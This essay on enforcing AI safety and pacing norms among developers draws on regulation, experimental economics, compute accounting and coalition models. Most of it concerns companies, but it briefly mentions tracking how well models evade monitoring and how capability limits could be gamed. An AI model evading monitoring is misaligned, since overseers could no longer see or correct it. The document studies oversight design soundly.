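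It is also hard to know how much of the improvement INPO caused. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger point out that when nearly every company in an industry joins a program at once, there is no comparison group. The commission also tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island. Most nuclear utilities at the time were regional monopolies, so a utility that shut a reactor for repairs did not lose customers to a faster rival, as an AI company that delays a model might. The two industries therefore support the fairly modest claim that an industry body can put real pressure on laggards when a public authority is ready to act on what it finds.

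### Legal penalties at the end of 2026

For AI, such an authority exists for only some norms. None of the main AI laws in the United States, the European Union or China requires a developer to limit how fast its capabilities advance, so refusing to do so is not in itself an offense under them, though refusing to assess risks or report incidents can be.

The European Union can impose the largest fines. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks, and report serious incidents. The Act presumes a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also demand access to a model and order the developer to restrict or withdraw it.

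A fine of 3 percent is small compared with the penalties needed in the race model, which range from a sixth to nearly two-thirds of the unsafe developer's expected earnings. Losing the European market would hurt much more. The law applies to any developer that sells models in Europe, wherever it is based, including developers that publish the weights of models in the most capable group. It generally does not cover research and testing before a model reaches the market, or models for purely military use. A developer willing to give up its European customers could largely ignore the law.

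The United States has no general federal requirement to test a frontier model before release. The Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive business practices, such as advertising safety tests that were never run. A company that makes no promises about safety isn't deceiving anyone, but the commission can also act against practices that unfairly cause consumers substantial injury. People harmed by a model can sue its developer for damages, but only after the harm is done.

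Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has required large AI developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report critical incidents. It applies these requirements to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10^26 operations. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, which is 0.005 percent of annual revenue for a $20 billion-a-year company. A similar New York law, with penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations, takes effect on January 1, 2027. State penalties may not last, because a December 2025 executive order directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

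The California law resembles the scheme that punishes only broken promises, except that it requires large developers to promise something. Each developer still writes most of its own promise, so one that rejects a particular safety norm can publish a framework that leaves that norm out and comply with the framework in full.

China regulates AI services more than the development of models. Under rules from 2023, a company must pass a security assessment before it offers the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion. The authorities can suspend a service that breaks the rules. The rules do not apply to models that a company develops but does not offer to the public in mainland China. Amendments to the Cybersecurity Law that took effect in January 2026 raised the top fine for the most serious security failures to 10 million yuan, about $1.4 million.

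The listed penalties understate what the Chinese government can do to a domestic company. In November 2020, two days before trading was due to begin, regulators stopped the stock market listing of the financial company Ant Group, which would have been the largest in history. If a Chinese developer refused to follow a norm the government cared about, the government would probably force it to comply. But Chinese law would not make the developer follow a norm the government did not share.

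## What others can see

A regulator can fine a company only for the violations it detects. In the token game, a fine of just over 12 tokens outweighs the gain from free riding if the free rider is certain to pay it. If others detect only a quarter of violations, the fine has to exceed 48 tokens, because the free rider expects to pay it one time in four. In general, if others detect a violation with probability *q*, the fine must be more than 1/*q* times the gain.

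Penalties can't grow without limit. A lone free rider earns 44 tokens in a round, so a fine of 48 would take more than it earned. The race model has a similar limit. When the prize is near and the chance of disaster is 60 percent, a penalty that is certain to be applied has to take a sixth of the unsafe developer's expected earnings to work. If others caught fewer than one violation in six, even a penalty that took all of those earnings would fail. When the chance of disaster is 10 percent, they would have to catch 63 percent of violations.

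Larger fines may also deter less than the formula implies. Baumann and Friehe found in *Proof beyond a reasonable doubt* that potential violators in a laboratory game responded strongly to the chance of punishment but not to its size. Sousa (2010) found in a public goods experiment that sanctions did not promote cooperation when enforcement was unlikely. Companies with legal departments may calculate more carefully than these participants did, but the results favor spending on detection over raising fines.

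The formula also assumes that nobody pays a fine by mistake. Suppose that others notice 25 percent of violations and wrongly accuse 10 percent of contributors. Free riding then raises the chance of a fine by only 15 percentage points, so the fine has to exceed 80 tokens. Mistaken fines would cost an honest contributor 8 tokens per round on average, two-thirds of what it gains when everyone cooperates.

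### Punishing the innocent

*Punishment Despite Reasonable Doubt* (Grechenig, Nicklisch and Thöni, 2010) tested what people do when they can't be sure who broke the norm. Students in Bonn played the token game for ten rounds in fixed groups of four, with 10 extra tokens per round. In most versions, they could spend these tokens on punishment, and each token spent took three from its target. Before punishing, each student saw a figure for each other member's contribution. Depending on the version, each figure was correct 100, 90 or 50 percent of the time and otherwise a random number.

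| Correct figures | Punishment | Average contribution | How often students punished | Average earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | Yes | 16.8 | 12.8% | 36.7 |
| 90% | Yes | 16.4 | 17.5% | 35.5 |
| 50% | Yes | 11.3 | 25.2% | 31.2 |
| 100% | No | 9.2 | – | 35.5 |
| 50% | No | 8.8 | – | 35.3 |

The fourth row comes from an earlier experiment in the same laboratory. When the figures were 90 percent correct, punishment still produced high contributions, but the students earned no more than students who couldn't punish at all. When the figures were right half the time, they earned much less. They could have avoided this loss by not punishing, but they punished about twice as often as students with perfect information, though a little more lightly each time.

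Many of the people the students punished had done nothing wrong. At 50 percent accuracy, a student who contributed all 20 tokens had a 62 percent chance of appearing to at least one other member to have contributed 10 or fewer, compared with 16 percent at 90 percent accuracy. For each punishment point they received, students who had contributed at least the average cut their next contribution by nearly half a token, while those who had contributed less raised theirs by about 0.7 tokens.

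Ambrus and Greiner (2012), in *Imperfect public monitoring with costly punishment*, ran a longer test with groups of three that played 50 rounds. Each player contributed either all 20 tokens or none, and every token in the pot returned 0.5 to each member. In the versions with errors, the public record wrongly showed one contribution in ten as a refusal, but it never showed a refusal as a contribution. Average earnings per round were:

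| Punishment | Correct records | Records with errors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.8 | 22.0 |
| Each token spent destroys 3 | 23.7 | 19.1 |
| Each token spent destroys 6 | 25.5 | 23.5 |

With errors and ordinary punishment, players earned 19.1 tokens, less than the 20 they would each have had if nobody had contributed or punished. The fall from 22.0 to 19.1 is significant in a regression but not in a simpler comparison of group averages, so the evidence that punishment did harm is weaker than the evidence that it stopped helping. Stronger punishment raised contributions to 16 tokens, but the fines used up most of the benefit.

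Players in this experiment couldn't follow one another's records from round to round. AI companies are identifiable, so their rivals could wait for a second bad report before reacting. With the same error rate, an honest contributor would have only a 1 percent chance of two bad records in a row. But a developer that broke the norm every other round would face a penalty only when an error made one of its honest rounds look like a refusal.

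Deciding on punishment as a group might also help. In *Individual, Dictator, and Democratic punishment in public good games* (Ambrus and Greiner, 2019), groups that punished by majority vote cooperated more and earned more than groups whose members punished individually, even when members saw each other's contributions imperfectly.

### When a violation looks like bad luck

Sometimes companies can't tell which rival broke an agreement. Green and Porter's *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (1984) models a cartel whose members agree to sell less to keep prices high. Each firm sees the market price but not how much the others sell, so a low price could mean that someone cheated or that demand fell.

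The firms deter cheating by agreeing that whenever the price drops below a certain level, they will all compete for a fixed period before cooperating again. Nobody then has a reason to cheat, so every price war follows a fall in demand. The firms may know this, but they have to compete anyway, because firms would start cheating if low prices went unpunished. In *A Study of Cartel Stability*, Porter (1983) found switches between cooperation and price wars that fit this account in the records of an American railroad cartel of the 1880s.

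In a similar version of the token game, players see only whether the pot looks short. Bad luck makes it look short in 10 percent of rounds when everyone contributes, and all four players respond by contributing nothing for a fixed number of rounds. If the players are patient, the stoppages have to be this long to deter a free rider:

| Chance that the pot looks short with one free rider | Rounds without contributions | Average earnings |
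|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2 | 30 |
| 60% | 3 | 29 |
| 25% | 20 | 24 |
| 20% or less | No length is enough | 20 |

When free riding is hard to notice, players who never cheat spend two-thirds of their time not cooperating. AI developers would be in this position if they could see only the industry's total number of serious incidents. They would have to abandon restraint after every bad run of incidents, even if they were fairly sure that nobody had cheated. Unlike a price war, which at least benefits customers, a lapse in safety testing puts the public at risk.

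Kandori (1992), in *Social Norms and Community Enforcement*, considered strangers who meet in changing pairs and never learn whom they are facing. A victim can't punish the cheat, so it cheats its later partners, and they do the same to theirs. The fear of starting this chain reaction can keep patient players honest, provided that victims are willing to cheat in turn rather than stop the spread. But a single mistake can start the same chain reaction as deliberate cheating. If each player makes a mistake in 1 percent of rounds, a group of four has about an even chance of starting a collapse within 17 rounds. In a group of 100, the chance is 63 percent in the first round alone.

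Camera and Casari (2009) tested anonymous groups of four in *Cooperation among Strangers under the Shadow of the Future*. After each round, the game had a 95 percent chance of continuing. Many participants cooperated even though they saw only what their own partners did. Publishing everyone's past choices promoted cooperation only when it identified the players. Groups also cooperated more when members could pay to punish a partner directly.

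Leading AI companies each know who the others are, so they are better placed than these strangers. People who download a model's weights and remove its safeguards may be anonymous. A developer that can't identify them can respond only by restricting everyone, for example by no longer publishing weights.

### Knowing how capable rivals are

Developers can punish a rival more accurately when they can see whether it tests its models. But better information about how capable those models are can make a race more dangerous, according to *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013).

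In their model, each team's ability to build AI is a random number between 0 and µ, and each team chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Each team's score is its ability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. A winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 30 percent chance of causing a disaster, which is equally bad for everyone. Enmity measures how much the teams dislike losing to each other. At an enmity of 1, a team finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster, and at 0 it finds it as good as winning.

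Their formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams:

| Enmity | Range of ability (µ) | Nobody knows any team's ability | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 75% | 83% | 83% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

In every row, risk is lowest when teams know neither ability. Teams that know both can tell when the race is close, and they cut safety most when it is. Teams that know neither can only weigh the average benefit of cutting safety, which is too small to justify any risk when ability varies widely.

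However, the safest column applies only if teams don't know their own ability. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the truth in 2013, when nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. Companies now measure their own models constantly, so the last two columns are more relevant, and the result there depends on the model's parameter values. If the range of ability is smaller than the enmity, revealing everyone's ability never raises the risk, and it lowers the risk whenever enmity is below 1.

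The model also assumes that teams without information still have accurate expectations. In the late 1950s, many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was ahead in long-range missiles, when in fact the United States was ahead. Mistakes like this can be dangerous in the model. At an enmity of 1, a team that knows it leads by 1 chooses full safety. If it wrongly believes that its lead is only 0.2 and that both sides know this, it chooses a safety level of 0.2 and runs an 80 percent risk of disaster.

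A refuser changes the result completely. Suppose that one of two teams takes no precautions whatever happens, so disaster is certain if it wins. The other team chooses the safety level that gives it the best chance of winning without a disaster. With an ability range of 2, the chances of disaster are:

| What the careful team knows | Rival also chooses its safety level (enmity 1) | Rival never takes precautions |
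|---|---|---|
| Neither team's ability | 0% | 85% |
| Its own ability | 33% | 83% |
| Both teams' abilities | 42% | 71% |

A careful team that knows it has a large lead can use that lead to work on safety, and one that knows its lead is small can avoid cutting safety more than it must. Since the refuser doesn't react to information, knowing more never hurts the careful team, whatever the range of ability. Careful developers may therefore be right to worry about comparing progress with one another, but they should want to know how capable a refuser is. Amodei's limit on an American slowdown requires the same knowledge, because a company can't slow down by the length of its lead without knowing that length.

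All of these risks arise because the teams can't make enforceable promises. If both teams kept to a verified safety level of 0.9, the risk would be 10 percent whatever they knew about each other's ability.

### Evaluators inside the company

The embedded evaluators that Amodei proposes would mainly observe conduct. They would report incidents and check whether a company keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators, as Amodei reported in November 2026.

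Someone with an employee's access could notice that a team had skipped a test or switched off a safeguard to finish a training run sooner. An outsider might learn about either only after an accident. Evaluators can also ask why a test is late before they report it, which should reduce false accusations. Avoiding such errors appears to matter a great deal, since an error rate of 10 percent was enough to cancel the benefit of punishment in the experiments.

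Evaluators are less likely to find a project that the company never shows them, especially if it runs on rented computers elsewhere. They also need protection from the company, because if it can dismiss them or block their reports, *q* may be high for the evaluators and close to zero for everyone else.

### Accounting for computing power

To catch hidden projects, inspectors need to know how a company uses all its computing power. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log every job on their chips, sort the jobs into categories, and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. An outside auditor would check them. In their example, a company uses 66 percent of its computing power to improve capabilities and 19 percent to serve customers. To slow down, the company would shift computing power from improving capabilities to serving customers and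 researching safety.

The published reports would also describe about 30 randomly chosen projects that the company had classified as something other than capability work, with larger projects more likely to be chosen. If a tenth of the computing in that category really went to capability work, the sample would have a 96 percent chance of including at least one such project. If the share were 2 percent, the chance would be only 45 percent. The auditor would still have to recognize the project as capability work.

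Capability work may be hard to recognize, because the same experiment can make a model both safer and more capable. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, want a definition that holds up when companies relabel their work to get around it. They would rather count harmless work as capability work than miss actual capability work. A strict rule that companies know in advance is different from a false accusation, because a company can plan for the rule even if it finds the classification unfair. Counting harmless work this way therefore conflicts less than it seems to with the evidence on punishing innocent people.

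Dean and Larsen consider their basic method too weak to verify a slowdown when companies have strong reasons to cheat. They think auditors could limit the error to about 6 percent with additional measures. If that means 6 percent of all the company's computing, a company that reported using 20 percent for capability work might be using 26 percent, nearly a third more. Executives could also lie, or use outside computers that never appear in the logs. Auditors also can't tell from the totals whether the company tested its models properly.

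### Why training compute is a poor guide to capability

Many rules estimate a model's capability from the computing power used to train it. California's, for example, sets a threshold of 10^26 operations. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 fell below that threshold, including some that advanced the frontier. Better algorithms produced much of the improvement. Anthropic now recommends a threshold of 10^25 operations, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

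Smaller training runs are also easier to hide. A run of 10^26 operations would take about 29,000 Nvidia H100 chips working for 100 days at 40 percent of their top speed, while a run of 10^25 would take about 2,900. backslashN (2026) argues in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that this is bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring large chip clusters.

The problem is less serious for disclosures that cover a company's whole computing budget because, unlike a threshold for a single training run, they count the experiments that lead to better algorithms. Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

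OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Lower loss usually means a better model, but the measure leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems through feedback. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese summary of Kaplan's article, compares two OpenAI models. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3, so a limit on loss would have stopped it first, even though it scored 137 on a combined measure of capability and o3 scored 149.

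Companies could also manipulate the measure. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, point out that a model that never produced the letter Z could be extremely capable and still have an infinitely bad score. An auditor would notice that trick but might miss subtler ones. The paper still supports such limits as one part of a larger system, since auditors could improve the standard as they discovered loopholes.

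Kaplan also recommends tracking what finished models can do, how well they can evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Testing finished models also has limits, because an evaluator with a small budget could underestimate what a well-funded user could do with the same model. *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (Tillman, 2026) explains that some models keep improving when they get far more computing per task than they ever used in training.

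### When a developer refuses inspection

Each method would catch different violations:

| Violation | Evaluators inside the company | Verified compute disclosures | Outside tests of released models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skipping a safety test | Likely to catch it | Miss it | Might find the resulting flaw |
| Concealing an incident | Likely to catch it | Miss it | Miss it |
| Using too much computing for capability work | Might catch it | Likely to catch it | Show only the results, after release |
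| Training secretly on outside computers | Need a leak or a paper trail | Need the supplier's records | Show only the results, after release |
| Any of these, by a developer that refuses inspection | No access | No disclosure | Show only what it releases |

Outsiders can still learn something about a developer that refuses inspection. Satellite images can reveal a large data center, suppliers know how many chips they have sold, and former employees may talk. Most of this information concerns the developer's size and capability, so it can help a careful rival judge its lead but rarely shows whether the developer skipped a safety test.

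Refusing inspection can also be evidence that a developer is careless, and that evidence gets stronger as more careful developers accept inspection. Suppose two of ten developers are careless and never admit inspectors. If four of the eight careful ones also refuse, perhaps to protect trade secrets, a third of the refusers are careless. If only one careful developer refuses, two-thirds of the refusers are careless.

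A government could also make inspection compulsory and penalize refusal directly. Unlike skipped tests, which are easy to hide, a refusal is visible to everyone, so the chance of detecting it is close to 100 percent. In the token game, the fine for refusal would therefore need to be only slightly more than 12 tokens, not 48, provided that the inspectors caught anyone who let them in and then cheated.

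## Developers who stay outside the agreement

A fine for refusing inspection works only on developers within reach of the authority that imposes it. A company in another country, or one whose government takes its side, can stay outside the agreement. The developers that want restraint then have to decide whether to go ahead with the agreement without that company.

### Voting down a partial agreement

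In the token game, three players who contribute all their tokens earn more than they would if nobody contributed, even if another player contributes nothing. So if they cared only about money, they should accept a commitment that binds only the three of them. *Institution Formation in Public Goods Games* (Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl, 2009) tested whether people do accept it.

In the main version of the experiment, 44 people in Amsterdam played 20 rounds in fixed groups of four. Each round, players said whether they would join an organization whose members had to contribute all 20 of their tokens. Those who were willing learned how many others were, then voted on whether to form it. The organization formed only if all of them voted yes, and it cost its members 2 tokens in total.

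When all four players were willing to join, the organization formed 69 percent of the time, and 94 percent of the time in the last five rounds. When only three were willing, it formed 23 percent of the time. Kosfeld and colleagues attribute the rejections of three-member organizations to fairness, since each member would have earned 23.3 tokens and the outsider 44.

However, a willing player gave up less than one token by voting no, because players still contributed 4.2 tokens on average when no organization formed, which gave each of them about 22.5. The same vote reduced the outsider's earnings by more than 21 tokens. Players may also have voted no as a tactic, because groups stayed together and an outsider who lost those earnings had a reason to join next time. In a second version, each token returned 0.65 instead of 0.4. Players approved a three-member organization only 37 percent of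 the time, even though it would have earned each member about 5 tokens more than the average without one.

These results suggest that some careful developers would refuse a deal that doesn't bind a rival, even if the deal benefits them. Refusing is a sensible tactic if the rival might give in, but if it never will, refusing only prevents the restraint that the other developers could have agreed to.

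### Shutting free riders out

A coalition has more power over free riders if it can keep the benefits of cooperation to itself. Cinyabuguma, Page and Putterman (2005), in *Cooperation under the threat of expulsion in a public goods experiment*, put students in groups of 16 and gave each of them 10 experimental dollars per round. Every dollar put in the pot returned 0.2 dollars to each member. After each round except the last, members could vote to expel one another. Expulsion required half the votes, and each person who had voted for it paid a small fee. Expelled players moved to a second group, where they received only 5 dollars a round and most soon stopped contributing.

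Over 15 rounds without expulsion, students' contributions fell from 67 to 8 percent of what they had. When the same students could expel one another, contributions began at 83 percent and reached nearly 98 percent in round 12. They expelled an average of 4.5 members per group. Students who played with expulsion twice expelled an average of only 1.25 members per group the second time, and everyone left in the main group contributed everything in rounds 10 to 13. Votes that fell short of a majority worked as warnings, and most low contributors responded by contributing more. Contributions collapsed in the final round, when students could no longer expel anyone.

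Cinyabuguma and colleagues point out that this remedy doesn't apply to goods like clean air, which nobody can withhold from a non-member. A lower risk of an engineered pandemic is another such good. An AI coalition could still withhold shared computing power, early warnings about attacks, or a label that customers trust, but this would matter only if the outsider wanted at least one of them.

### Why treaties stay small or shallow

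Environmental treaties face the same difficulty, because there is no world government to make countries sign. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, studies treaties that must hold without outside enforcement. In one of his models, members choose what is best for them as a group, while each country outside the treaty does what is best for itself.

For example, suppose ten developers each choose how many units of restraint to supply. Each unit adds 1 to every developer's payoff, and supplying *q* units lowers the supplier's own payoff by *q*²/2. A developer acting alone supplies one unit. Each member of a coalition of *k* developers supplies *k* units, because at that point one more unit would lower its own payoff by as much as it would add to the members' payoffs combined.

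| Members | Each member earns | A member that left would earn |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 9.5 |
| 3 | 11.5 | 11.5 |
| 4 | 14 | 15.5 |
| 10 | 50 | 81.5 |

The coalition can't grow beyond three members, because a fourth would do better outside. Three members raise total restraint from 10 units to 16. The seven outsiders therefore don't eliminate restraint, but it remains far below the 100 units that full cooperation would produce.

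Members could threaten to abandon restraint if anyone leaves. In his second model, Barrett requires the treaty to be renegotiation-proof, meaning that when the time comes to punish a cheat, members must not prefer to forgive it. Suppose a cheat in the token game must make amends by contributing 20 tokens in a round when all the others withhold theirs. Each of the others earns 28 in that round. In a group of three, each would earn only 24 from full cooperation, so they are willing to punish. In a group of four, each would earn 32 from full cooperation, so they would rather forgive, and their threat is not credible.

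If each token returned only 0.005 to every player, the same threat would work with up to 201 players. But they would gain almost nothing, since full cooperation would earn each of them 20.1 tokens instead of 20. Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, reaches the same conclusion about countries. Depending on the problem, the number of countries that a self-enforcing treaty can sustain ranges from fewer than three to more than 200, but a treaty can sustain cooperation among all countries only when the gains are small.

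The token game allows a way around this limit. If only two of the other players withhold their tokens, each of them earns 4 more than under full cooperation, whatever the size of the group, so they are willing to punish. The cheat loses 16 by making amends, more than the 12 it gained. A large coalition could therefore discipline a member that cheats by appointing a few others to punish it. This works only on a member that wants to return, and it does nothing about a developer that never joined.

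### Clubs that penalize outsiders

In 2015, the economist William Nordhaus proposed that countries form a climate club whose members would agree on a minimum price for carbon emissions and charge a uniform tariff on imports from non-members. In his simulations, no coalition that cut emissions much was stable without penalties, but small tariffs were enough to sustain a large coalition.

The size of the penalty depends on how much the club demands. Suppose that all ten developers in the earlier example join a club with a fixed requirement, and the others keep to it if one leaves:

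| Units of restraint required | Each earns if all ten join | Gain from leaving alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 18 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 25.5 | 2 |
| 5 | 37.5 | 8 |
| 10 | 50 | 40.5 |

A club that requires three units achieves about two-fifths of the possible gain and needs a penalty of just over 2. Achieving the full gain would require a penalty twenty times as large. If penalties are limited, a modest norm that everyone follows may achieve more than a strict one that most developers ignore.

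The members also have to be willing to impose the penalty. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, warns that trade restrictions strong enough to work may lack credibility and legitimacy. He recommends separate but linked agreements on individual gases instead of one treaty on everything. For AI, this would mean agreeing on testing or incident reports without waiting for agreement on pacing.

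Denying outsiders access to advanced chips seems like a natural penalty for an AI club to impose, because the United States and its allies control much of the supply. This penalty gives outsiders a reason to join only if joining restores their access. Amodei wants the United States to negotiate with China while maintaining export controls. Controls that stay in place whatever China does can slow Chinese developers, but don't give those developers a reason to accept restraint.

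A club could also attract members with rewards. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (Kapelko, 2026), a theoretical proposal, describes a body that would pair up developers to share computing power and data, charge them a fee, and spend the money on safety research. Developers that bypassed the fee would lose access to future deals. If bypassing the fee saved a developer 2 units, but a typical deal were worth 18 units to it after the fee, a developer that expected even one more deal would have little reason to cheat.

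Sharing computing power and data also speeds up the race. Kapelko therefore sets the fee to match the extra danger, and shows that the scheme fails if too much of the research it funds also improves capabilities. This is a serious weakness because safety research is hard to separate from capabilities research. A developer that already has plenty of chips and data might not find the deals worth the fee.

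### Spending a lead

If a coalition can't bring an outsider in, it can still slow down for as long as it stays ahead. Suppose the outsider is nine months behind, and the coalition drops to half speed. The outsider catches up after 18 months. In that time the coalition makes only nine months' worth of progress, so it has gained nine months of delay.

| Coalition's speed | Outsider catches up after | Coalition's progress by then | Delay gained |
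|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9 months | 0 months' worth | 9 months |
| 50% | 18 months | 9 months' worth | 9 months |
| 75% | 36 months | 27 months' worth | 9 months |
| 90% | 90 months | 81 months' worth | 9 months |

The delay the coalition can gain is always equal to its lead, and its speed determines only when it uses up that lead. It probably shouldn't use all of it, because it would then be level with a rival that takes no precautions. If it kept three months of a nine-month lead in reserve, it could gain only six months of delay.

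The timing of the coalition's slowdown also matters. Amodei argues that slowing down in 2023 would have made little sense, because researchers could not have learned much about dangerous models from the weak ones available then. He thinks an extra year or two now, before models reach critical capabilities, could greatly reduce the risk. A nine-month lead would not give the coalition that much time.

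The slowdowns that companies have discussed would use up only part of a nine-month lead. Amodei suggests that a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve its successors. Lifland estimates that if this wait began in January 2027 and applied to every improvement, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Delaying the first stage of training by six weeks while research continues would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. These are medians with wide uncertainty, but they suggest that a nine-month lead leaves room for a longer wait than Amodei proposes.

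### What makes the lead longer or shorter

The delay equals the lead only if the outsider keeps to the coalition's original speed. If chip controls cut the outsider to 80 percent of that speed, a coalition at half speed would stay ahead for 30 months and gain 15 months of delay. If the controls cut the outsider to 50 percent, it would never catch up.

Chhabra (2025) told a Senate hearing on behalf of Anthropic that access to advanced chips and the tools for making them is the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so it has a commercial interest in restricting that access as well as a safety argument for doing so.

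Outsiders can also advance through distillation, which means training their own models on the answers of another developer's model. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington*, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. The same article mentions chip smuggling and Chinese companies' use of American computing power through data centers in other countries.

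Copying might also make a slowdown more effective. *America First*, an online essay, suggests that if foreign developers build on what American companies release, slowing those releases would slow them too. Suppose half of an outsider's progress depends on the leaders' progress. When the coalition drops to half speed, the outsider drops to 75 percent, and a nine-month lead produces 18 months of delay. The essay describes this idea as speculation and calls for measurements of how much foreign models depend on American ones. Planning around 18 months would be risky until somebody measures this.

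A thief who steals a model's weights can wipe out the coalition's lead in a day. If that happened six months after the coalition slowed to half speed, it would have gained three months instead of nine. A developer that openly published a frontier model would have much the same effect without breaking any law. Better algorithms are harder to contain than chips, since a researcher can take an idea to another company. Kaplan found that algorithms have driven much of the recent progress, so a lead in chips is less secure than it looks.

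Estimates of the gap between American and Chinese developers are rough. The research group Epoch AI estimated at the start of 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average since 2023. That figure excludes unreleased models on both sides. Anthropic describes the American lead in computing power as substantial. The often-quoted lead of 12 to 24 months comes from Anthropic's scenario for 2028, which assumes that the United States first stops the smuggling, the foreign cloud access and the copying.

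### A leader that waits and a follower that races

The calculation so far takes the outsider's speed as given, but an outsider that also feared a disaster might slow down once it had caught up. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) work out when two firms that care only about profit would slow down without any agreement.

Each firm chooses a speed between 0 and 1 and can change it at any time. Its profit grows with its own capability and shrinks with its rival's. A safety threshold represents the state of safety research and preparation. It rises at a constant speed *g*, which is below a firm's top speed. Whenever the more capable firm is above the threshold, a disaster may happen that permanently ends both firms' profits.

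Fudenberg and Koh call it pacing when a leader at the threshold advances only as fast as the threshold does, while the follower races to catch up. Once they are level, both keep to the threshold and run no risk. The alternative is that both race forever.

A firm's profit grows at rate α from its own full-speed progress and shrinks at rate β from its rival's. A firm that slows from full speed to *g* gives up profit growth of (1 − *g*)α, but gets back (1 − *g*)β if its rival slows too. Firms can therefore sustain mutual restraint if the rate of disaster from racing is at least (1 − *g*)(α − β). Waiting while the rival races is worthwhile only if that rate is above (1 − *g*)α.

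Suppose α is 2 and β is 1 per year, so that profits grow about 2.7-fold a year when both firms race side by side. If the risk is the same at any distance above the threshold, the yearly chances of disaster at these two cutoffs are:

| Speed of the safety threshold (*g*) | Mutual restraint can last above | Leader waits even if the rival never slows, above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 39% | 63% |
| 0.9 | 10% | 18% |

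Faster safety progress makes restraint easier, since a firm loses less by keeping to the threshold. Between the two cutoffs, racing and pacing are both stable, and the result depends on what the firms expect of each other. In one example from this range, waiting leads to permanent safety if the follower stops once it catches up. If the follower never stops, the leader earns, relative to its current profits, 0.3396 by waiting and 0.3448 by racing at once. Because the gap is 1.5 percent, a leader that gave even a little weight to harm outside the firm might still wait.

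In this model, a leader above the upper cutoff gains by waiting for a while, even against a rival that never slows. It resumes racing by the time the rival catches up, because from then on the rival's capability determines the risk. Holding back would then cost the leader profit without making a disaster less likely.

A coalition also can't tell by watching a rival race whether the rival plans to stop. Until it catches up, a follower that intends to stop at the threshold races just like one that will never agree to stop. Talks might reveal the difference, or the coalition might learn it only after losing its lead.

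Waiting too long to slow down can rule out restraint altogether. If the leader is already far above the threshold, it loses more than it gains by pausing long enough for safety to catch up, so it keeps racing. Hidden progress can also undermine restraint. If each firm sees its rival's models only six months after development and *g* is 0.5, a firm that breaks the pattern of restraint gains a three-month lead before anyone notices. Between the cutoffs, restraint may then fail unless the delay is short.

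In the model, the safety threshold rises whatever the firms do, but if researchers need capable AI models to study, as Amodei believes, a pause could also slow safety research. The model also has only two firms, and both know the risk. But a follower that thought the danger was imaginary would have no reason to stop when it caught up, however high the risk was.

### Slowing within the lead or pausing to negotiate

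Amodei would limit any slowdown to what the American lead allows. In his November essay, he rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. But he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe safe AI was impossible.

Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, American developers would resume as slowly as they could without losing, while trying to slow China down. This fallback is close to what Amodei proposes now, except that the pause would already have used up part of the American lead.

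Suppose the lead is seven months and the United States wants to keep three in reserve. A full pause would leave four months for negotiations, and half speed would leave eight. The extra months are an advantage of Amodei's approach, since arms control talks often take years. A pause is a more convincing signal because the United States gives up more, and China could verify it more easily than a change of speed. The signal might not work, though, because Chinese officials who share the suspicion in Global Times might see a pause as a trick or a chance to catch up.

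The two also disagree about how much time safety requires. If one or two years would be enough, a lead of several months, extended by chip controls and better security, might provide much of that time. But if Lifland is right that it takes many years, the outsider has to join the agreement.

In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) questions whether being overtaken would be a disaster. He agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but asks how a small advantage in AI models would lead to military domination when manufacturing, energy and alliances also count. If a short Chinese lead were tolerable, the coalition could use up its whole lead rather than keep some in reserve. That would be dangerous if AI speeds up AI research, because a small Chinese lead could then grow quickly.

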